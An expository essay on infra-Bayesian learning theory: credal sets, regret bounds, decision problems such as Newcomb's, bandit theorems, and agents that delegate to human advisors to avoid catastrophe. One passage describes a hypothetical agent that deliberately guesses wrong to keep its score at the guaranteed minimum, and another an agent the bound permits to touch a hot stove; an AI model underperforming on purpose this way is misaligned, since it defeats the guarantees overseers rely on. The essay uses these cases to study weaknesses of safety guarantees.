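Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why a Bayesian couldn't spread a prior over all the distributions in the set. She answered that averaging them produces a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the even-numbered bits even though the agent knows nothing about them. An agent can only compute with fairly simple distributions, so it becomes certain that the whole sequence is fairly simple. In the alternating coin example, if an agent always guesses the bit it thinks is more likely, some sequence of even-numbered bits makes every guess about them wrong, which leaves the agent with 0.5 per step.

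But the guarantee can fall well short of what is possible. Suppose that each even bit is a one with probability 0.9, and that none of the agent's hypotheses includes this. Guessing one on every even bit would earn 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 per step, but the regret bound still guarantees only 0.75. An agent that guesses the even bits by coin toss forever has zero infra-Bayesian regret, even though it earns 0.20 less per step than an agent that learned the pattern.

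A better hypothesis class narrows this gap. Suppose we add the hypothesis that odd bits are zero and each even bit is a one with probability at least 0.8, regardless of the earlier bits. This hypothesis is true in the same world, and guessing one on every even bit guarantees 0.9 under it. An agent with low regret under both hypotheses must therefore earn nearly 0.9. So infra-Bayesianism still needs good hypotheses, but a hypothesis can describe the world only partially, provided the description is true and informative enough to be worth acting on. This requirement is much weaker than needing a completely true hypothesis, but nobody has shown that an agent of practical size could meet it in the real world.

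The bound also doesn't ensure that the agent acts on everything it has learned. An agent could use a good learning method on the even bits, and so get about 90% of them right in this world, but deliberately guess an odd bit wrong whenever its average rises above 0.75. It would get about 40% of the odd bits wrong, even though the rule for them is simple. It would still earn about 0.75, which satisfies the guarantee under the original hypothesis. A theorem about total reward doesn't exclude this agent, although no sensible designer would build it. This matters for safety because people often care more about one particular mistake than about the average.

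It also matters what the agent is compared with. In a discussion of infra-Bayesian learning, Vinayak Pathak suggested keeping ordinary regret, which compares an agent with one that knows the environment, and using a credal set only for the prior. The agent would then be judged by its average regret under the worst prior in the set. This is Bayesian regret if the set contains a single prior, and worst-case regret over all environments if it contains every prior.

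The example with the bits shows why this doesn't solve the original problem. Someone who knew all the even bits would earn 1 per step. If fair coin tosses choose the even bits, no agent can expect more than 0.75 per step, so every agent falls short by 0.25 per step on some sequences, however long it learns. Infra-Bayesian regret instead compares the agent with the best reward that can be guaranteed, which an agent can achieve. Pathak accepted the objection and said he had lost sight of the original goal.

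### Updating without abandoning the plan

So far the agent has chosen its whole policy in advance. An agent that learns as it goes also needs a rule for revising its beliefs. Kosoy and Appel found that the obvious rule, applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the credal set, can lead the agent to abandon a plan that was good by its own standards.

An urn like the one Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 illustrates the problem. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, must bet on red or black, and receives 1 if the bet is right.

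Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. Betting on black wins with any black or yellow ball, so the chance is 60 in 90 whatever the proportions of black and yellow. Betting on red wins with any red or yellow ball, so the chance is only 30 in 90 in the worst case, where there are no yellow balls. The agent should therefore plan to bet on black.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red ranges from one third, if there are no yellow balls, to one, if all 60 are yellow, so the chance of black ranges from two thirds to zero. Red now has the better worst case, one third against zero. The agent therefore switches to red and gives up the plan that guaranteed it two thirds, even though that plan already allowed for what it has learned.

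Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this by still counting the value of the branches that the agent has ruled out. Suppose there are y yellow balls. Before the draw, these contributed y/90 to the agent's expected reward, and the rule adds that amount to the value of each bet. A bet on black is then worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is always 60/90. A bet on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which could be as low as 30/90, so the agent stays with black.

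In general, each distribution in the set keeps its original weight on what the agent has observed and is paired with a number for the expected reward in the branches that didn't happen. The rule then rescales the set as a whole rather than each distribution separately. A plain credal set can't include these numbers, so Kosoy and Appel use more general objects called *infradistributions*. The forum writer adamShimi says the benefit is that updates don't throw away useful information. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the rule is equivalent to one from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, expressed in different mathematical language.

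The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's revised beliefs depend on what it wants and on what it would have received in situations it now knows it isn't in. Ordinary Bayesian updating keeps beliefs and goals separate. If the yellow ball had paid nothing, for example, betting on red would have been the better plan from the start, even though the evidence about the urn would have been the same.

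### Agents that others can predict

Non-realizability also arises when the environment contains something that can predict the agent, because the agent then can't perfectly model its predictor. Such a predictor is usually called Omega.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a Bayesian, Bob, and two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega chooses which one to ask, and Bob may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that his bet is independent of the answer to whichever question he gets, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks a question Bob would get wrong whenever there is one. Bob has only a one in four chance of being right on both, so he loses three bets in four, for an average loss of 47.5 cents per bet. An infra-Bayesian agent makes no assumption about how Omega chooses and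 judges each option by its worst case. That is a loss for any bet and zero for refusing, so the agent refuses.

This argument against Bayesianism in general is weaker than it looks, because a Bayesian whose hypotheses included "I lose three quarters of these bets" would also refuse the bets after enough rounds. Bob could adopt that hypothesis, but only by giving up his assumption about cause and effect. The example shows that one natural set of beliefs is exploitable, and that the infra-Bayesian agent is safe without having to guess how Omega operates.

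Newcomb's problem is the best-known case of this kind. One box visibly contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Agents that follow causal decision theory judge an action only by its effects, so they take both boxes, since the money is already in place. They leave with $1,000 because Omega predicted this choice.

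*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* represents the problem by making the predicted policy part of the hidden state of the world. At the start of each round, any prediction is possible. If the agent then acts as predicted, it receives the corresponding sum. If it acts differently, the situation counts as a logical contradiction, and the round ends with the best possible score. This gives the agent no reason to defy Omega, because it judges policies by their worst case, which is never the outcome with the best possible score.

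Let $1 million count as a reward of 1 and $1,000 as 0. If Omega predicts the agent's choice incorrectly, the contradiction gives the agent a reward of 1 whichever choice it makes. If Omega predicts correctly, the agent gets 1 for taking one box and 0 for taking both. The minimum reward is therefore 1 for taking one box and 0 for taking both, so taking one box is the better policy. If this model is among the hypotheses of an agent that plays many rounds, the agent must settle on taking one box to achieve low regret.

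Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, also recommends taking one box. But it fails against a blackmailer who can predict the agent's choice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that termites have done $1 million of damage to the agent's house. The blackmailer knows whether they have, and sends a letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay $1,000, or if there are termites and the agent won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But an agent that pays receives the letter 99% of the time and on average loses $10,990, compared with $10,000 for one that refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as a causal decision theorist would.

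Both older theories fail at counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, however, an agent following either theory considers only the $100 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because it has carried forward the value of the tails branch, just as it did with the yellow balls.

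Updateless decision theory also chooses whole policies in advance, and it recommends the same actions. When a reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why one shouldn't just combine updateless decision theory with Bayesianism, the main reason given was realizability. Kosoy adds that nobody had given updateless decision theory a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism, and claims to have solved a very large class of these problems, though not necessarily all of them. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* likewise states a condition under which its method approximates the best policy.

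### Rival answers

As Kosoy reports, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs, learns to predict bits that follow a computable rule even when no computer could generate the rest of the sequence. In the bit example, an ideal Bayesian with this prior therefore learns that the odd bits are zero, though none of its hypotheses matches the whole sequence. However, the prior is uncomputable, and the proof covers only rules without randomness. Kosoy's 2023 list of open problems included rules with randomness, priors with limited computing resources, and agents whose actions affect what happens. The result weakens the claim that Bayesians must fail when the truth is outside their hypothesis class, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for practical agents.

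Learning theory conventionally handles this case with agnostic learning. A typical agnostic bound on total loss is the sum of two terms. The first grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as in the realizable case. The second is a constant times the number of rounds times the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis. Suppose the first term is the square root of the number of rounds, the distance is 0.02 and the constant is 1. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 100 + 200 = 300. After a million rounds it is 1,000 + 20,000 = 21,000, almost all of it from the second term. The average loss per round may never fall below 0.02.

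A bound that depends on how far the closest hypothesis is from the truth is useful when some hypothesis is nearly right about everything. Infra-Bayesianism suits an agent with a hypothesis that is exactly right about some things and makes no predictions about others. For example, a hypothesis that predicts only the odd bits of a sequence has no sensible distance from the truth until someone adds predictions for the even bits, and those may be badly wrong.

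Kosoy's own objection is more technical. As far as she can tell, an agent that does best on average under its prior needn't satisfy an agnostic bound, and Bayesian regret has no obvious agnostic counterpart. She proposes translating the agnostic problem into infra-Bayesian terms by replacing each ordinary hypothesis with one that allows every environment but guarantees less the further the environment is from the original hypothesis. Learning these new hypotheses amounts to agnostic learning. The two approaches are therefore less like competitors, and choosing infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove the loss from having hypotheses far from the truth.

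Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein addressed the grain-of-truth problem more directly. They gave each agent access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions like the one in matching pennies by answering some borderline questions at random. Agents with such an oracle can include each other among their hypotheses. Kosoy objects that many different reflective oracles are possible and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if somebody had designed them to be compatible. An AI facing a rival's system couldn't assume that both used the same oracle.

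Infra-Bayesian agents don't need a shared oracle, because each can leave the other's behaviour partly open. This works well in matching pennies, where tossing a fair coin guarantees either player half the wins. It works less well when the players could cooperate. Suppose two hunters each get 1 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 0.4 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who leaves the other's choice completely open takes the hare, because 0.4 is the most it can guarantee. Two such hunters get 0.4 each when they could have had 1 each. To do better, they need hypotheses under which each can rely on the other to cooperate, and the theory doesn't yet supply these. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, where Appel and Kosoy first presented the theory (under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa), calls its application to several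 agents more speculative.

Logical induction, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces the prior with something like a prediction market. Simple programs trade bets on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as the agent's probabilities. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. No trader has to predict everything. If the odd-numbered bits of a sequence are all zero, a trader that bets only on that pattern can profit until the prices reflect it.

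Kosoy gives four reasons why logical induction isn't enough for agents that reason about their own computations. It guarantees good beliefs, while she wants guarantees about achieving goals. Its guarantees concern the long run, without useful rates. It takes no account of whether the computation is feasible, and it doesn't use what it learns to improve its own learning. Her point about goals is the strongest, since an agent can have excellent probabilities for mathematical statements and still choose badly. The point about feasible computation also applies to infra-Bayesianism until someone finds a frugal universal prior. Infra-Bayesianism offers more on rates, and *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announces regret bounds for a broad range of problems.

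Steven Byrnes worries that algorithms simple enough to have provable regret bounds may never be capable enough to matter, and this concern applies to all these approaches. Kosoy favours infra-Bayesianism mainly for what else it produces, including two results she doesn't see how to get from any rival. These are its treatment of Newcomb-like problems and infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension meant to remove the agent's privileged viewpoint. Someone who already thinks alignment depends on these problems has a good reason to develop the theory, but someone who mainly wants a learner to cope with imperfect hypotheses has less reason to choose the full theory over agnostic bounds.

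Credal sets are useful without the rest of Kosoy's programme. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) uses them in mainstream statistical learning, for models used on data that differ from their training data. It proposes inferring the credal set from several training sets, whose differences indicate how much the data may vary. An agent in an open-ended world has no such collection of past worlds to infer its credal sets from, so its designers have to build in suitable hypotheses from the start.

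## What has been proved so far

An agent with suitable hypotheses still has to learn which of them are true, and it should do so quickly even in the worst case that the true ones allow. An early result by Kosoy shows that a patient enough agent can learn any class of hypotheses if each hypothesis has finitely many hidden states and lets the agent get from any state to any other, but the result gives no learning rate. Theorems with explicit rates came later, first for bandits, the problem of choosing repeatedly between options.

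### Bandits with credal sets

Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), studies bandits in which each arm has a credal set instead of a fixed distribution. In each round, the agent picks an arm, and then an imaginary opponent picks any distribution from that arm's set. The opponent's choice may depend on the whole history. The agent knows which assignments of credal sets to arms are possible, but not which is true. Regret here means infra-Bayesian regret summed over N rounds.

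In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. People in one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and another road crosses both routes. The average number of outings and the average traffic on the crossing road stay the same, but the split between beach and cinema can change for any reason, including the lights.

Suppose a full cycle of the lights takes 60 seconds and there are twice as many outings as trips on the crossing road. If the light on a route is red for r seconds, a driver arrives during the red with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait over all drivers is r²/120 seconds. In the worst case everyone takes the route with the longer red light, so the best plan makes the red lights on both routes equally long. When delays on the crossing road are also counted, the best length is 30 seconds on each route, which gives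 an average wait of 7.5 seconds per light. The agent has to learn two averages to find this plan, without having to predict where people will go.

Ordinary bandit theory doesn't cover this example, because the results of a given setting have no fixed distribution. Theories that allow an opponent usually need the reward to vary regularly with the arm when there are infinitely many arms. That condition could fail here, because drivers might all change route once a red light passes a certain length.

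Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set, then picks again. If the arm yields at least what the chosen hypothesis guarantees, the agent has no regret even if the hypothesis is false, because the true one guarantees no more. If the arm yields less, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

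Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that hardly grows with N, the expected regret of IUCB is at most

(R / sine) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N.

The letters describe the hypothesis class:

- D is the dimension of the space in which the hypotheses lie.
- W is the number of independent linear equations that a hypothesis imposes on the average outcome.
- R is large when, for some arm, changing the hypothesis in one direction alters the predictions far more than changing it in another.
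- The sine belongs to the shallowest angle between the surface that those equations define and the boundary of the possible outcomes. It is near zero when the surface almost grazes the boundary.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, so it covers the infinitely many ways of setting the lights. In some natural cases, R and the sine don't weaken the bound much. For example, if each hypothesis fixes some of the conditional probabilities in a sequence of n events, the sine is 1 and R is at most 4n.

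Kosoy also proved lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm. They show that regret must sometimes grow in proportion to D, at least as fast as the cube root of R, and almost as fast as the square root of 1/sine, if not faster. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is large, and she doesn't know whether W is needed at all.

The upper bound applies only to hypotheses made of equations. It covers "outings average 800 a day" but not "outings average at least 800 a day". This restriction is justified because, for one family of inequalities in n dimensions, regret must grow at least as fast as N to the power (n − 3)/(n − 1). The exponent is 0.8 when n is 11 and 0.98 when n is 101, at which point the agent is barely learning. The hypothesis that each even bit is a one with probability at least 0.8 is also an inequality, though agents can learn such hypotheses by other methods when there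 are finitely many arms.

Ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of D features, are a special case of Kosoy's setting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, IUCB's regret bound for them after N rounds is D²√N, while Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already achieved D√N. With 20 features and a million rounds, these bounds are 400,000 and 20,000.

A second theorem shows that regret grows only as the logarithm of N, provided a clear gap separates the best choices from the rest. However, the coefficient can be enormous. In a repeated game where each side has 10 moves, it is about 100^(17/3), or 200 billion, divided by the gap. If we set the gap and the hidden constants to 1, the bound is useless for the first three trillion rounds because it exceeds the most the agent could lose. An older method has regret of about √(10N) in the same game, or roughly 3,200 after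 a million rounds.

These bounds also limit only expected regret. An expected loss of 1% of the achievable reward can mean a 1% chance of losing all of it, so Kosoy lists a bound that holds with high probability among the next steps. She also set aside computing time. IUCB has to search its remaining hypotheses and all the arms for the highest worst-case value, and the thesis does not establish when a computer can do this efficiently.

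### Which classes an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, dropped the linear structure, so that a hypothesis can assign any credal set to each action, and looked for a general test of whether an agent can learn a class of hypotheses. They call a class learnable if regret grows no faster than N^p for some p below 1. This is stricter than requiring average regret to vanish, since regret of N/log N would meet that requirement but not theirs.

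Their test adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient measures, roughly, how much an agent can lose per round while learning almost nothing. Suppose the agent estimates that the left arm pays out 60% of the time and the right arm 50%. A rival hypothesis agrees about the left arm but puts the right arm at 70%. If the agent always pulls the left arm and the rival is true, it loses 0.1 per round and never finds out. If it pulls the right arm 5% of the time, it loses only 0.005 per round when its estimate is correct, and it gathers evidence that would show the estimate is wrong if the rival were true.

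To compute the coefficient, one chooses action probabilities that minimize the largest loss under any hypothesis that is hard to distinguish from the estimate. A number ε sets how similar to the estimate a hypothesis must be to count. Appel and Kosoy use a gradual cut-off, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight.

With credal sets, unlike ordinary hypotheses, an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7. If the agent expects 0.9 and the actual average is 0.8, its estimate is consistent with the hypothesis but too high by an average of 0.1 per pull. A good estimation method therefore has to stay close to every true hypothesis and also avoid overestimating the reward.

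Appel and Kosoy achieve both with a betting market, an idea they took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate strays from it. A pessimistic bettor profits when the estimate is too optimistic. The algorithm chooses the estimate so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. Because the total is fixed, no bettor can keep profiting forever, so neither kind of error can last long. With a thousand hypotheses, the expected squared distances between the estimate and a true hypothesis add up to at most about 12 over the whole run, with 99% probability. With a million hypotheses, the bound is about 19.

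The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimation method exists. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The estimation condition matters because the market needs either finitely many hypotheses or infinitely many that a modest number of examples can approximate.

The test is less informative about how fast an agent can learn. These are the rates for three cases, leaving out constants, logarithms and the cost of estimation:

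| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret at most | Regret at least | Range after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | N^(1/2) | theorem doesn't apply | up to 1,000 |
| ε^(1/2) | N^(3/4) | N^(1/2) | 1,000 to 32,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | N^(5/6) | N^(3/4) | 32,000 to 100,000 |

Foster and colleagues have much tighter lower bounds for ordinary hypotheses.

For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new method reduces the bound's dependence on the dimension D from D² to D when there are finitely many actions and observations. This matches the classical dependence and closes the gap the thesis left a year earlier. The bound still depends on R and the sine.

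### Tasks with several steps

Appel and Kosoy also treat tasks in which the agent moves between states, unlike bandit problems, where pulling an arm doesn't change which arms are available in the next round. In each of N episodes, the agent takes L steps among S states, choosing from A actions at each step. A hypothesis gives a credal set over the next state and reward for each pair of state and action. Every episode starts from the same state, so no mistake is permanent.

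Their regret bound is L√(S³AN), ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound, from research on learning in games, was L²(SAN²)^(1/3), where one factor of L comes from a different scaling of the rewards. The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes, N, but faster with the number of states, S. If both bounds use the same reward scale, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new one is smaller only when N exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

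The proof shows that an agent can act well without learning what most of its actions would do. The full class of hypotheses is too large for the estimation method, so Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a much simpler one. For every step and state, the replacement has one recommended action and a minimum for that action's reward plus the value of the next state. It makes no predictions about any other action. If the original hypothesis is true, so is its replacement, and an agent with low regret under the replacement also has low regret under the original.

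This setting also gives a good reason to compare the agent with the best guaranteed value. Earlier work had shown that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, and the weaker comparison avoids this growth.

The main omission is again computation. The algorithm treats a whole policy as a single action, and even a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps has 4^50 (about 10^30) deterministic policies. No one yet knows whether a fast algorithm can keep regret proportional to √N with a reasonable dependence on the other quantities. Such an algorithm exists for games in which the agent sees its opponent's moves. But the opponent here stands for whatever the hypotheses leave open, and Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural to assume that the agent can observe the opponent's choices.

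### Counting mistakes

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) counts wrong predictions instead of rewards. In each round, the learner sees a question and gives a set of possible answers. A hypothesis specifies which answers are allowed for each question. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if its set leaves out the actual answer, and an underconfidence mistake if its set includes an answer that the true hypothesis forbids.

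One of her examples is a program that compresses files by learning their syntax. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next character has to be another equals sign. After "2==" it could be a 3 or an x, but not a #. The program doesn't need to learn how likely each permitted character is, which may be much harder than learning the syntax.

In the classical version, where each question has one correct answer, either some learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes however long it runs, or the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of questions, N. Kosoy proved that allowing ambiguous answers adds exactly one more possibility, in which the number of mistakes grows like √N, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any hypothesis class with finitely many possible answers.

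A small example shows where the √N comes from. Suppose every question allows both 0 and 1, except for one unknown question that allows only 1. A learner that keeps giving both answers to that question is wrong each time but never finds out, because the actual answer is always in its set. At some point it has to answer only 1. One sensible rule is to give both answers until a question has come up 100 times with the answer 1 every time, then give only 1 until a 0 appears.

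Over 10,000 rounds, this rule leads to at most 100 mistakes on the special question. The learner can be wrong only once on any other question, and only after that question has used up 100 rounds, so these mistakes also number at most 100, for a total of at most 200. By Kosoy's theorem, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100, and randomness could improve this by at most a constant factor.

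The same three rates appear in an older problem called apple tasting, where the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. Kosoy showed that apple tasting is essentially a special case of her setting, which explains why the rates match.

The theorem assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, although that hypothesis may leave most things unspecified. Her first attempts to remove this assumption suggest that the classical methods don't work without it. She also leaves for later work hypotheses that allow sets of probability distributions, as in the rest of infra-Bayesianism.

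In one respect, a bound on mistakes is stronger than a bound on total reward, because good luck on one question can't make up for an error on another.

### When things go unexpectedly well

An agent with a low regret bound can still behave in worse ways than making a few wrong guesses. A critic who worked through the theory in detail concluded that its general performance guarantees are rather weak so far, because they allow foolish behaviour when the environment is more favourable than the agent's hypotheses can explain.

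Suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 in each round and incurs a loss of 10 for every 1. It also chooses between an action with no loss and a useless action that adds a loss of 1. Each of its hypotheses gives a range for the probability of a 1, and the range is the same in every round. One possible policy takes the useless action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the action with no loss.

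This policy has low infra-Bayesian regret. If a hypothesis keeps the probability of a 1 well below certainty, the alternating pattern soon breaks by chance. If the hypothesis allows the opponent to produce a 1 at any time, the opponent can maintain the pattern, but the agent then loses only 6 per round, 5 from the observations and 1 from the useless action. It would lose 10 per round if the opponent produced only 1s. The worst case is therefore a world in which the pattern never develops, so the policy's flaw doesn't affect its regret. But if the observations do alternate, the agent needlessly loses 1 per round forever.

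Adding a hypothesis that every other bit is 0 would fix this, and a hypothesis can sometimes help even when it captures only part of the pattern. For example, a sequence might have a 1 at each position that isn't divisible by any square number above 1, and a 0 everywhere else. About 61% of its bits are then 1s. If the agent has the hypothesis that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, two thirds of the positions are left free, and the agent loses about 6.7 per round against an opponent that fills them all with 1s. A policy that takes the useless action whenever it sees the actual sequence loses 6.1 + 1 = 7.1 per round. Its regret under the hypothesis is therefore at least 0.4 per round, so a low regret bound rules it out.

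The hypothesis works because it explains nearly all of the agent's good luck. The unexplained part is worth about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 that the agent would waste. In general, the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the hypotheses explain what goes right, including things unrelated to the decision at hand.

The critic gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns it. If the agent then has some good luck, such as finding a coin, it is doing better than its hypotheses guarantee, and the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. One remedy would be a hypothesis that the stove burns and that everything else causes at most some average loss over a fixed period. But in a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck, every fixed period eventually fails. Averaging over the agent's whole life doesn't work either, because hypotheses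 that depend on how long the agent expects to live can be impossible to learn. For example, the agent would have to get burned for half its life to test whether a stove turns things to gold after that long.

Kosoy accepted that the bound doesn't exclude touching the stove, but replied that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it. An algorithm like IUCB follows the best policy for some hypothesis that still fits the evidence, so it touches the stove only if that policy includes doing so. She looked for a stronger condition that would rule out the behaviour, but her first version failed because two hypotheses can both be true without any policy being best for both. She also suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, since there will always be some hypothesis under which it could do some good.

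I find the reply convincing about IUCB, but it relies on how the algorithm works rather than on the regret bound. That matters because the programme aims to replace informal arguments about safety with theorems. The critic also still found it odd that a change in the weather could cancel a guarantee about a stove, and the reply doesn't resolve this.

### Scrutiny from other learning theorists

The Conference on Learning Theory, a leading peer-reviewed venue in the field, published Appel and Kosoy's paper in its 2025 proceedings. The paper is 83 pages long, and everything after the first 13 is proofs, according to *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. Acceptance is good evidence that specialists found the results new and interesting, but weaker evidence that anyone checked every step of the proofs.

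Learning theorists also had some involvement in the other two works. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who co-wrote a standard textbook on machine learning theory, supervised Kosoy's thesis. Kosoy credits Shay Moran, another learning theorist, with the suggestion to look at apple tasting. Neither the supervision nor the suggestion shows that other researchers are using credal sets to solve problems of their own.

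These papers mostly apply ideas from mainstream learning theory to the agenda, rather than the reverse. The most likely exception is the bound for tasks with several steps, because it improves on a result about learning in games, and someone who studies games could use it without taking any view on alignment.

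## How a bound on regret could become a guarantee of safety

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses, but the reward can stand for anything. To turn the bound into a guarantee of safety, someone has to choose a *desideratum*, a formal condition on behaviour, so that only a safe agent can score close to the best possible. As a toy example, suppose an agent scores 1 if nobody dies and at most 0.5 if somebody does, and some policy is sure to score 1. If the agent's regret is at most 0.01, the chance of a death is at most 2%, because each percentage point of that chance lowers the agent's expected score by at least 0.005.

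The guarantee depends on how much a disaster lowers the agent's score. If a death lowered it by only 0.01, the same bound would allow an agent that causes one every time. Discounting can shrink the penalty for late disasters without anyone intending it. With a discount factor of 0.9999, everything after step 50,000 makes up less than 0.7% of the total reward. An agent could act perfectly until then, walk into a trap, and still have regret below 0.01. So a guarantee of safety needs either a score that penalizes late disasters as much as early ones or a separate argument that the agent avoids them.

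### Handing a step to a human

Most regret bounds avoid the problem of traps by assuming that there are none or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms relying on fresh starts eventually enter every trap they come across. She instead lets the agent hand any step to a human advisor, then watch what the advisor does and what happens next.

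Her theorem assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and that in every state it has a probability of more than ε of taking a best long-term action. If ε is 0.1, the advisor can choose worse actions in nearly nine steps out of ten, as long as none of them destroys long-term value. The agent and the advisor must also have the same set of actions, as they would if both typed on the same keyboard.

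The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It then repeats three steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed period.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action in this state, it hands the step to the advisor.
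3. It updates its beliefs after each observation and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the real advisor might take, so it never enters a trap. Misleading evidence could make it discard that hypothesis, but the chance that this ever happens is at most ηN. With 10 hypotheses (N) and a threshold (η) of 0.001, that is 1%. This protection covers the whole future, including late traps that barely affect a discounted score. It comes from how the algorithm works, and the regret bound alone wouldn't provide it.

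The bound is still useful because it rules out an agent that is safe but never learns anything. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who acts at random satisfies the assumptions, and an agent that always delegated would do no better than chance. Kosoy proved that regret is at most a constant times N^(3/2) × (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. (This leaves out a logarithm and factors for the number of actions, for 1/ε and for the loss from recoverable mistakes.) The number of delegated steps grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks ahead 10,000 times further, the bound on its regret falls to a tenth while the number of delegated steps rises about tenfold. The agent can therefore far outperform its advisor while delegating a vanishing share of steps.

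The guarantee takes a very long time to become informative. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 10 actions, and ε is 0.1. Even if we set the unknown constant to 1 and assume that recoverable mistakes cause no loss, the bound falls below 1, the most an agent can lose, only when the agent looks ahead more than 46 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the agent must look ahead 92 trillion steps.

The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent's designer has to know the discount factor in advance. It also assumes that one of the hypotheses correctly describes both the environment and the advisor. Infra-Bayesianism, which came a year later, aims to remove this kind of assumption, but the theorem's protection against traps depends on that assumption. If every hypothesis is wrong, all of them can imply that the advisor might take an action that the real advisor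 would never take.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Berkeley researchers Plaut, Zhu and Russell have since studied the same arrangement without Bayesian beliefs. Their paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), scores each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, then multiplies the scores. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. A late disaster counts as much as an early one. Regret is the probability that the human mentor would avoid catastrophe throughout, minus the probability that the agent does. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of them.

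They assume throughout that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. They proved that the goal is impossible in general even with this assumption. Suppose situations are points between 0 and 1, that range is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. A wrong action increases the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000, although the mentor is perfectly safe.

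The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn by ordinary methods if no mistake were fatal. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and sometimes asks the mentor for help to update the weights. It also asks whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take the proposed action in a similar enough situation. It therefore makes few mistakes, and each does little harm because the same action was right in a similar situation.

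When a single number describes each situation, regret after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/3) and the number of times the agent asks for help grows like T^(5/6), ignoring constants and logarithms. After a million steps, these come to 0.01 and 100,000. So the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor but still asks for help on a tenth of the steps.

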